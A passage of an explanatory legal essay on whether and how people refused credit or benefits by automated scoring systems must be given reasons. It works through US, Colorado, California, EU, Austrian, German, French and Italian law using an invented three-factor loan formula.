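Neither letter mentions debt, although repaying 5,000 euros would have been enough for approval. The Senate committee hoped that applicants would learn where their credit was deficient, and by that standard both letters are accurate. A counterfactual would be more useful to an applicant who wanted advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan treat principal reasons and counterfactuals together because both highlight a few features and omit the rest, but here they highlight different ones.

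### Reasons from machine-learning models

The two methods suit a traditional scorecard, which assigns points to each factor separately. A neural network doesn't, so the lender has no single number of points for debt to compare with an average.

Lenders therefore usually compute feature-relevance scores, often with SHAP or a similar method, and report the features that lowered the result most. On the invented formula, SHAP gives exactly the differences in the table, and the baseline determines which of the two columns it reproduces. LIME meets the legal standard less well. Its only negative slope is for debt, so a lender that looked for negative numbers would name debt, which neither official method does. The CFPB also accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. This is hard to verify for a neural network, because the lender would need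 the results of the official methods, which depend on points that the network doesn't have.

The lender must then turn the features into words. A model might use ten separate measures of how close a person's credit cards are to their limits, and the lender would describe all ten with a single phrase such as "high balances on credit cards". The main reason can depend on whether the lender ranks the features before or after grouping them. If each of the ten measures took two points off the score and a recent missed payment took off five, the missed payment would come first in a ranking of single features, but the card measures would come first if grouped, because together they took off 20 points. The official interpretation was written before this was a common problem and doesn't address it.

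In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, evaluated explanation tools from seven companies, along with free ones including SHAP and LIME. They tested the tools on credit models ranging from simple regressions to neural networks. One test was whether the features a tool named for a refused applicant mattered to the model's prediction. Some tools identified such features reliably, even for the complex models. But no tool was best at everything, and the results depended a good deal on which tool a lender chose and how the lender used it.

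This is encouraging for lenders who want to use complex models, since it suggests that they don't have to guess at their reasons. But it doesn't show whether those reasons meet the legal standard. A tool can find features that moved the prediction without settling which comparison group to use, and with the invented formula, changing only the comparison group changed the letter.

### The circulars and their withdrawal

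The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which state how it interprets the law. In the first, from 2022, it said that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by claiming that its model is too complicated to understand, and can't lawfully use a model if doing so leaves it unable to identify its specific reasons. The bureau added that explanations computed after the fact are approximations, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which might be impossible for some models.

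The 2023 circular concerned the sample forms in Appendix C to Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. Proper use of these forms satisfies the duty to give reasons. The CFPB warned that ticking the nearest box is not proper use if the real reason isn't on the list. For example, if a model lowered an applicant's score because of their profession, giving "insufficient income" as the reason would probably be unlawful. The CFPB also wanted lenders to give more detail when they used unusual data. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

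The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center counted 67 in all in its summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). In the notice, published in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and made compliance easier, and that it was reducing its enforcement anyway. It said that many of the documents went further than the statutes allow, but didn't say this of either circular in particular. It also left open reissuing some of the documents.

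The withdrawal may have changed practice more than it changed the law. The Act still entitles applicants to specific reasons, Regulation B still rules out "you didn't reach the score" as a reason, and the official interpretation still requires lenders to name the factors they actually scored. Most of what the circulars contained follows from these texts. For example, a lender that doesn't know why its model refused someone can't accurately describe the factors. Applicants can still sue, and the CFPB's notice lists other regulators with overlapping powers, including the states and the Federal Trade Commission. But a lender now has less reason to expect a federal investigation over a vague letter.

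The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, puts new conditions on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and removes all references to disparate impact, which is discrimination through a rule that looks neutral but falls harder on one group. The duty to give reasons remains the same, but the removal of disparate impact affects what applicants can do with those reasons. A young applicant who reads "length of credit history" might suspect that the three points a year work against young people in general. The CFPB no longer regards such an effect as a violation of the Act, though Greenberg Traurig thinks it is unclear whether the courts will agree.

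### Colorado's additions

Two states are about to require more, and not only from lenders. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits when an automated system's output materially influences them. A person who gets a bad outcome must receive, within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it. They must also be told how to find out the system's name, its developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used.

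The letter must also explain the right to correct inaccurate data and the right to have a human reconsider the decision where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply defer to the system. If a clerk had entered the applicant's debts as 6 instead of 1, the applicant could use these rights to get the figure corrected and the refusal reviewed. The right to correction doesn't cover the score or other predictions and opinions.

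Principal reasons appear in the rules that Colorado's attorney general has to write, not in the statute itself. The August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), borrows the federal standard, including the rule that merely referring to internal policies is not enough. It would go further than the federal standard by requiring an organisation to disclose any score or inference that a reason rested on. For an inference, such as a guess at somebody's social class from their address and past jobs, the organisation would also have to disclose the data behind it. The law firm Ogletree Deakins interprets the draft to mean that an organisation unable to explain its principal reasons accurately would not comply, which is close to what the CFPB held in the circular it withdrew.

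In one of the draft's examples, a tenant has to pay a double deposit, and the landlord gives as the principal reason a risk score of 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score. The invented lender could similarly write that the reason was a score of 30, based on income, debts and credit history. That letter has a number the federal notice lacks, but it lists every input without singling any out. It would probably be too vague under Regulation B, because it amounts to saying that the applicant's score was too low. A lender in Colorado has to satisfy both laws. The state act allows a single letter if the federal notice also contains what Colorado requires. The American Financial Services Association (2026), which represents lenders, welcomed the draft's guidance on when a notice meets that condition.

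These details may still change. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and scheduled a hearing for the 26th, and the act requires final rules by 1 January. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would have almost no time to comply, and asked for at least twelve months. The department has promised only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a refused applicant who gets a poor letter can complain but can't sue under it. Organisations usually get 60 days to correct a violation.

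### California's right to ask about the logic

California's rules also take effect for automated decisions on 1 January 2027. The California Office of Administrative Law approved them in September 2025 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). They are narrower than Colorado's act in two ways. First, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only where a system makes the decision without real human involvement. If a loan officer understood the score, considered the other evidence and had the power to depart from the score, the decision would fall outside California's rules, but Colorado's act would still cover it. Second, the state privacy law behind California's rules exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, which means many bank customers will get nothing from the rules. *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (Consumer Finance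 Monitor, 2026) points out that Colorado's act covers data that California's rules leave out.

Where the California rules do apply, people have to ask for an explanation, but they should get a fuller one. According to the National Law Review, the business must explain in plain language the specific purpose for which it used the system, the outcome, and how it used the system's output to reach that outcome. It must also give enough information about the logic for the person to understand how the system turned their data into that output. A list of principal reasons would hardly do this, because "income" doesn't explain how 36, 6 and 2 became 30.

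For the invented lender, the natural answer is the formula with the applicant's figures filled in. If the lender also disclosed the threshold, the applicant could work out all three ways of gaining ten points, including repaying debt, which both federal methods leave out. A lender that uses a neural network has no such formula to offer, and the rules' general wording doesn't settle whether SHAP values, a few counterfactuals or a description of the model would be enough. That wording comes from the California statute, which, as quoted in a comment letter published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), calls for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The same phrase appears in the European Union's data protection law, and courts there have already had to decide what it means.

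## The right to an explanation in European law

The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to give people this information when obtaining their personal data, whether from them or from somebody else. Article 15 lets people ask for it later. In each case the organisation must also tell them that it makes automated decisions and what consequences it expects these to have.

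All three articles refer to the decisions that Article 22 restricts. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 22 still applies if a human reviewer merely follows the score. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the restriction to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging anyone's behaviour solely by automated processing.

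None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but a recital can't create a right that the articles don't contain.

### The dispute over whether the right exists

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the General Data Protection Regulation would in effect create a right to explanation. In a 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the regulation contains no such right. They pointed out that an earlier draft of the regulation had put the right in the binding text and that legislators moved it to the preamble.

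Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi also distinguished a general account of how a system works, which an organisation can give in advance, from an account of one decision, which it can give only afterwards. Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is any decision, so they can require only the general account. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so they thought it also required only the general account. On their reading, the invented lender would only have to say that it scores applicants on income, debt and credit history.

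Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that it is meaningful if it helps that person use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of account are separate. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, knowing how it works and which data went in leaves nothing more to explain. This is plainly true of the invented formula, but it is little help with an inscrutable model.

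The argument from the drafting history seems strong for Article 22. The argument about Article 15 is weaker, because people can use that article years after a decision, and they would gain little from a second copy of the general notice they received at the start.

According to Górski, national courts at first mostly accepted that people did not have to be told enough to recalculate their own scores, and an appeal court in Amsterdam held in 2023 that a company had to disclose only the weights that applied to everyone. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) before it rules, said people should get both the general weights and the reasons for their own result.

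### When a score is itself a decision

That opinion concerned SCHUFA, the German credit agency. A bank had refused a customer a loan because of a SCHUFA score, and the customer asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. But the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the number, so if SCHUFA had been right, the customer could have been left without an explanation from either company.

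In December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The credit agency then owes the person an explanation and must also qualify for one of the three exceptions in Article 22. The second requirement can be the more serious. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* describes an energy supplier that turned a customer down within minutes because of a score from the agency KSV1870. The score meant a 3.53% chance of default within a year, so the customer was likely to pay according to the agency's own model. The privacy group noyb's *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* reports that the Austrian data protection authority found the score to be a prohibited decision.

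Courts have since disagreed about how a person can prove that a company drew strongly on a score. A regional court in Bavaria made this fairly easy. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to several banks for loans of about 2,500 to 3,000 euros, and all had refused. The court presumed that companies that pay for scores rely on them, so the credit agency had to show otherwise. The woman still had to show that each company had turned her down, and the judge went through the list of enquiries with her one by one.

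Two higher courts have been stricter. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) holds that a possibility of influence isn't enough. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered a case in which a mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. The lower court had found that a bad score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set the ruling aside because the lower court had never established that the company made such a decision about this man.

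That follows the wording of Article 15 closely, but it disadvantages customers who don't know that a decision was made about them. A shop can leave "pay by invoice" off a customer's list of options without saying that other people see it. The customer then has to prove that a decision was made before getting the information that would have revealed it.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

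The CJEU settled most of the dispute about content in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a contract of ten euros a month with a customer, identified only as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by a company that now belongs to the Dun & Bradstreet group.

When CK asked for an explanation, the credit company gave her a score and told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. This didn't explain the refusal, because the score indicated very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't afford ten euros a month.

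The data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. The company went to court, claiming that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, refused to do so, saying the company had already done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna had to decide exactly what the company must hand over. The court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list that is easy to apply to the invented loan.

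| What the expert thought necessary | For the applicant with 30 points |
|---|---|
| The personal data that went into each factor | Income 36, debt 6, history 2 |
| The mathematical formula | income − 2 × debt + 3 × years of history |
| The value the person got for each factor | 36, −12 and 6 |
| The ranges within which different data get the same value | None, because every change in a figure changes the points |

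The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check that the rule on paper was the one the company used. The Vienna court thought this essential because the company could otherwise supply false information, and it appeared to have done so in CK's case.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

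The Vienna court asked the CJEU what makes information "meaningful". The CJEU first compared translations of the GDPR. The Dutch version calls for useful information and the Romanian for relevant information, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The CJEU decided that all these meanings apply together. The Czech version has "procedure" and the Polish has "principles" where the English has "logic". The CJEU used both words in its ruling that people can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form.

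The CJEU based this mainly on the purpose of the right. People who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't properly state their view or contest it, so Article 15 has to give them enough information to do so. The court cited recital 71 in support and called this a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the system works and of the result it produced. This is very close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued that neither Article 22 nor Article 15 contains the right. They were right about Article 22, but the CJEU found the right in Article 15.

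The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a company can't satisfy the requirement merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain even a complicated system, and the explanation must at least let people understand which of their data the system used.

The invented lender's formula is hardly "complex", since it has only three terms. A letter that shows how 36, 6 and 2 make 30, and says that a loan needs 40, is shorter than most bank letters. It would very probably be a sufficient explanation, though a printout of a learned model's internal values certainly would not.

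The CJEU was less generous about letting people check an explanation. The words "actually applied" mean that a company breaks the law if it describes a procedure it didn't use, and the CJEU told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the result that led to the refusal. But CK didn't get a right to see other people's scores. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal other people's data or a trade secret, it must give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian statute generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow such a general rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

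This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves the checking to officials rather than the person, and they may have neither the time nor the expertise. The Vienna court, for example, had needed an expert.

### What paragraph 62 says about counterfactuals

Paragraph 62 of the judgment lends support to counterfactual explanations. The CJEU wrote that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person the extent to which a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

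"Could" makes this optional, and "inter alia" means that other kinds of explanation may also suffice. A lender can therefore comply without ever mentioning a counterfactual. The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), took the same view in a letter to the credit agencies' trade association two weeks later. It wrote that companies could provide counterfactual information, that a merely general description would probably be insufficient, and that the explanation must concern the individual case.

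Paragraph 62 also allows explanations other than the nearest counterfactual. "With debts of 1,000 euros instead of 6,000, you would have got the loan" fits the wording, but so do "every thousand euros less debt adds two points" and a table of all three ways to reach 40. The CJEU didn't say who chooses among them. A letter about debt alone would satisfy paragraph 62 on a generous reading, but it wouldn't tell the applicant that the lender had also used income and credit history, and the preceding paragraph requires people to be able to understand which data were used. A lender that sends a single counterfactual should at least add a list of the data it used.

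Such a letter might still not serve the purpose the CJEU had in mind, since someone who has read only about debts cannot contest the three points for each year of credit history. The "principles" seem to include those points, even if one permitted way of explaining the result leaves them out.

A credit agency also faces a practical difficulty in giving the explanation. Dun & Bradstreet could work out how different data would have changed CK's score, but only the phone operator knew what score it required. In the agency's explanation, a "different result" can only mean a different score, and CK would need the operator's cutoff to know whether she would have got the contract.

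### Feature-relevance scores after the judgment

The Vienna court asked, among other things, about the "influence" of each input variable on the rating. Feature-relevance scores are supposed to measure this, so a direct answer would have been very useful. The CJEU combined the question with several others and answered them all with its general standard. It did not decide whether companies must state each variable's influence.

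SHAP values might therefore form part of a lawful explanation, but the lender would need to explain what the applicant's −4, +8 and −18 for income, debt and credit history mean. If the formula is linear, the lender can restate them as variations of the kind paragraph 62 describes, for example by saying that the applicant would have scored 18 points more with an average credit history. With a complex model this restatement may be false, because Shapley values are averages over many switches. LIME's simpler model, like any imitation, may not describe the procedure the lender actually applied.

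The average of all applicants may also be difficult to get. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof decided in June 2026 that the general economic statistics behind a score aren't the person's own data, so people can't demand them under the ordinary right to see their file. The court left open whether people can demand these statistics as part of the logic behind a decision. This average is also a general statistic, but a SHAP value can't be interpreted without it, so anyone who explains a decision with SHAP should have to include it.

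The court in Bayreuth went further than the CJEU by requiring a numerical explanation. For every score it had sent to the companies in question, the credit agency must tell the woman which of her data it used and what the score would have been without each item. If several similar items make no difference individually, the agency must group them and state the score without the whole group. It must also pay her 3,000 euros in damages. PPC Land reports that a court in Wiesbaden likewise ordered SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind a score of 85.96%.

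The grouping rule addresses part of the problem of the two fires. If any one of five recent loan enquiries is enough to lower a score, leaving them out one at a time would suggest that none of them mattered. But the rule covers only similar items, so it wouldn't help an applicant the strict lender refused for both a low income and a short credit history.

It is harder to define a score "without" an item. The order is clear when the item can be missing from a file, as a record of an unpaid bill can. For income, the agency has to choose a replacement value, as SHAP does. The invented lender could use zero or the average applicant's income.

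| Item left out | Score if it counts as zero | Score with the average instead |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −6 | 34 |
| Debt | 42 | 22 |
| Credit history | 24 | 48 |

The applicant's actual score is 30. In the first column, debt hurt the applicant and credit history helped, while the second column shows the opposite. The company could comply with an order worded this way by providing either column, so even a court that asks for exact numbers leaves the choice of baseline to the company.

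### What the Austrian court ordered in May 2025

CK's case went back to the Vienna court. On 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht), which had been waiting for the CJEU's judgment, decided a parallel case that another person had brought against a credit agency. According to an earlier order in that case, *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024), the agency disclosed that it used payment history, debt collection, insolvencies, and facts such as age and training. It said that income, payment behaviour and line of business mattered most, and that it assumed a higher risk of default for young people. It treated any further detail about the weights as a trade secret.

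PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the court ordered the agency to provide a proper explanation within four weeks or face enforcement. The agency had originally denied making automated decisions. The complainant learned only during the proceedings that it had sent other companies a rating of 2.02, which meant very good creditworthiness. The court also rejected the claim of trade secrecy, because the agency had not said which information was secret and, despite repeated requests, had not submitted it for the court to weigh.

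The order applies the CJEU's general standard, so the agency still has to work out what explanation would be sufficient. The Bayreuth order is easier to enforce because anyone can check whether the agency has supplied a number for each item.

### Two newer laws with different objects

Under the GDPR, a lender can avoid the duty to explain the logic of its automated system by having a loan officer genuinely consider each case. Two newer EU laws require an explanation even then, but they differ in what must be explained.

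| | When it applies | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Whoever makes it, including a credit agency whose score decides the matter | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data, and the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
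| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | The organisation that uses the system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The rules in the Consumer Credit Directive have applied since 20 November 2026. Besides getting an explanation, consumers can state their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Górski considers the directive much clearer than the GDPR about when it applies, since automated processing need only be "involved", but no clearer about what the explanation must contain. The "logic" could mean anything from the fact that the lender used an AI system to a complete set of formulas. Because the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, Górski uses the GDPR to interpret it, in which case the CJEU's judgment would apply to both.

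The directive's reference to effects on the decision adds to what a lender must explain. The invented lender would have to explain that the score alone led to the refusal, and it could hardly do so without mentioning the cutoff of 40. If it had combined the score with an officer's judgment, it would have to say how much the score counted. A lender that buys its scores may not know the logic it has to explain, so it will need to get an explanation from the credit agency first.

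The directive also limits which information a lender may use. The information must be relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate, and it must concern the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The consumer can check an explanation against these limits. The person who asked what their flat had to do with their finances could raise that question with a lender as a legal objection.

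Article 86 of the AI Act concerns the decision more than the calculation. If an officer refused the applicant partly because of a score and partly because of an insecure job, both would presumably be "main elements" of the decision. A list of SHAP values would omit the job if the system never used it. The Act doesn't define "main elements", so, as with the "principal reasons" of US law, somebody has to decide which ones are main. Article 86 also covers only AI systems, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that merely carry out rules people wrote. If an executive picked the weights of the invented formula by hand, Article 86 wouldn't apply to it.

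Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether Article 86 covers credit scoring. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people a loan among the high-risk uses, so it falls under the article's first paragraph. But under the third paragraph, the right applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers an explanation.

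The words "to the extent" support a narrower reading, in which Article 86 still applies where the other laws leave gaps. For example, the directive doesn't cover mortgages, and if a bank employee seriously weighs a mortgage applicant's score, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply either. The same gap could affect someone like CK if a shop assistant had the final say on the phone contract. For ordinary consumer loans, Górski's conclusion seems right in practice, since a lender that satisfies the directive will already have done most of what Article 86 requires. For the other cases, the narrower reading fits the text better.

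### Dates, pending changes and the United Kingdom

The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. Raposo (2026) explains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027. High-risk systems that serve as safety components of products got an extra year, until August 2028. Raposo thinks the EU has mostly just given itself more time. It is less clear whether people must also wait for their right under Article 86. The article is in a section on remedies, not in the chapter on high-risk systems, but a right that depends on a system being high-risk is hard to apply before the rules for such systems take effect.

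A separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would also change Article 22 of the GDPR. The article would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A lender could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The Datenschutzbehörde writes in *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that the wider package goes well beyond technical adjustments, and it expects negotiations to last at least two to three years. Until they end, Article 22 applies in its original form.

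The United Kingdom has already made a similar change. Rijo reports that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Article 22B keeps strict limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations may otherwise make significant automated decisions, but Article 22C requires them to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets the government add detail by regulation.

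A British version of the invented lender could therefore refuse the applicant automatically without relying on a contract, a special law or consent, because income, debt and credit history aren't especially sensitive data in this sense. Article 22C doesn't specify whether "information" about the refusal includes the reasons for it. British courts may consider the CJEU's judgment in CK's case when interpreting their own law, but it doesn't bind them.

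## Reasons and justification in decisions by public authorities and courts

Data protection law treats a tax office much like a bank, but public authorities and courts also have an older duty to give reasons for their decisions. For lawyers, a reason must place the case under a general rule, be the actual ground for the decision, and be one the law allows the authority to rely on. To test an automated refusal against these conditions, suppose the invented lender is a city that offers cheap loans for home insulation. It uses the same formula and cutoff of 40, and the applicant still has 30 points.

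### Reasons as rules

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If the city refuses a loan "because your credit history is shorter than three years", it implies that a history under three years is normally a ground for refusal. The city would look arbitrary if it then approved an applicant with a two-year history without pointing to some difference. People who give reasons therefore commit themselves to deciding similar cases the same way, although a strong enough consideration in a later case can override the commitment. This helps explain why the law sometimes lets people decide without giving reasons. An American jury announces only its verdict, so it creates no such commitment for later trials.

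The commitment can also do harm. *Judges as Rulemakers* (Sherwin, 2006) describes how the facts of the case before a judge can seem more typical than they are, so that a reason that suits that case makes a poor rule for others. *Setting precedents without making norms?* (Stevens, 2020) argues that judges must base their decisions on reasons and state them, but may sometimes serve the law better by not turning them into a precise general rule.

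With the average of all applicants as the baseline, a SHAP list gives the refused applicant's credit history a score of −18. This makes the credit history look like the reason for the refusal, even though someone else with the same credit history can get the loan.

| | Refused applicant | SHAP value | Approved applicant | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 36 | −4 | 50 | +10 |
| Debt | 6 | +8 | 8 | +4 |
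| Years of history | 2 | −18 | 2 | −18 |
| Score | 30 | | 40 | |

Sending the applicant the number −18 doesn't commit the city to anything unless it also sends the cutoff and the rule that combines the three features. The judges Stevens has in mind give reasons without a precise rule, but they leave considerations that later judges can weigh. The number −18 only shows how far one person's history is from an average, so Stevens's argument doesn't help a defender of SHAP who wants to call the list a reason. If the number for a two-year history were −21 next year, the applicant couldn't tell whether the city had raised the weight from 3 to 3.5 or the average history had grown from eight years to nine.

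The formula treats like cases alike more reliably than most officials do. Everyone with an income of 36, debts of 6 and a history of two years gets 30 points and the same decision until somebody retrains the model or moves the cutoff. Public authorities may change their rules, but US federal agencies, for example, have to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. An applicant can hold the city to such a standard only if the city has told them the rule.

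### The ground actually relied on

The American law on this point comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a company had bought its stock while it was reorganising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange it for shares in the new company because it thought earlier court rulings required the refusal. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not require it, and held that it could uphold the Commission's decision only on the grounds the Commission had given. The Commission then made the same decision again, this time based on its own experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

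The Chenery principle requires the authority to choose the ground for its decision and prevents its lawyers from substituting another one later, though it doesn't guarantee a better result. Suppose a clerk had entered the applicant's debts as 6 instead of 1, and the correct score was 40. The city's lawyers could not defend the refusal in court by arguing that the applicant has an insecure job. The city could make a new decision on that ground, but only if its rules allowed it to consider jobs.

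Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights similarly obliges the EU administration to give reasons for its decisions. The Court of Justice normally expects an institution to give these reasons with the decision, and the institution usually can't supply them for the first time in court. The reasons need not cover every fact, but they must let the person affected see why the authority decided as it did and let a court review the decision.

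SHAP values meet this condition fairly well, because a tool calculates them by running the program that made the decision. But the comparison with an average isn't part of the program, and somebody may choose it long after the refusal. "36 − 12 + 6 = 30, and we need 40" describes the actual ground more accurately, unless an official made the final decision and also considered something else.

### Grounds the law allows

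A public authority may also consider only what the law permits. If the law behind the city's programme reserves the loans for residents who can repay them, credit history is probably a lawful ground, but the number of complaints the applicant has made about the city is not, even if it predicts missed payments. A feature-relevance list would present both as a name with a number. A lawyer could spot the unlawful feature in the list, but would already have to know the law.

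The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why a written reason can reveal more than a score. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, report that the tax authorities used a fraud-detection model that was twice as likely to flag people with two nationalities. The authorities then made families repay their benefits. According to Górski, officials relied on the results because the "computer said so". An official who had to write "we suspect you partly because you have two nationalities" might have noticed the problem.

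### French disclosure and the ban on self-revising rules

French authorities must state the legal and factual grounds for most unfavourable decisions. If an algorithm contributed, people can also ask how and how much. According to an amendment put to the Assemblée nationale, the authority must then also disclose the data and their sources, the parameters and any weights it applied to the person's situation, and the operations it carried out. The amendment's sponsors thought this insufficient and proposed a trial in which citizens would check the algorithms for discriminatory bias.

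For the city loan, the French duty would require the city to disclose the three figures, the weights of 1, −2 and 3, and the sum that gives 30. The cutoff is presumably a parameter too, so the city would also have to disclose it. The applicant would then have the rule and the ground the city actually relied on. In the separate statement of legal grounds, the city would have to show that the law lets it use them.

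In 2018, the French parliament allowed authorities to make more kinds of decisions by algorithm alone. Opponents argued before the Constitutional Council that authorities would hand over their rule-making power to systems that write their own rules, and that nobody could know those rules in advance. The Council upheld the law on strict conditions. An authority may not decide by algorithm alone if it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The authority must also understand the system well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied to the person. The Council therefore concluded that no authority may decide solely by an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

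This clearly excludes a system that adjusts its weights every night with nobody checking. It is less clear whether it excludes a neural network that engineers train once and officials then approve, since that network no longer adjusts its weights. The duty to explain in detail came from an amendment in the Assemblée nationale. Its sponsors wanted to stop authorities from using algorithms they could not explain, and gave deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as an example. If the duty is read as the sponsors intended, an authority may not lawfully base a decision solely on the approved network unless it can explain the network, and a SHAP list would hardly count as an explanation "in detail".

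The French family benefits fund, CNAF, scores households to choose whom to check, though the score itself doesn't refuse anyone benefits. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net reports that 25 organisations are now asking France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to ban the system. They began the case in October 2024, and a year later France's Defender of Rights, an official ombudsman, supported their claim of discrimination. Solidaires (2026), a trade union federation among the claimants, adds that an internal CNAF study from 2025 acknowledged discriminatory effects. CNAF first refused to release source code, then published it, but the claimants say transparency isn't enough. They expected a hearing in spring 2026. CNAF has used a new model since the start of 2026 and has set up an ethics committee that includes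 associations of benefit recipients.

The claimants are right that publishing the source code doesn't address their main complaint. The code shows which features raise a family's score, but not whether the law permits the fund to inspect poorer families more often. And a family that is only inspected may never receive a decision that must come with reasons.

### The algorithm as an administrative rule

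Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, has gone furthest in treating a program as law. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts. Some were sent far from home, although teachers ranked below them got the posts they wanted, and nobody could say why. In April 2019 the court held that the inability to understand the assignments was enough by itself to make the procedure defective. It reasoned that an algorithm used by an authority is in effect a general administrative rule, so people must be able to know it and judges must be able to review it fully. The authority must also explain the technical formula by translating it into the legal rule behind it.

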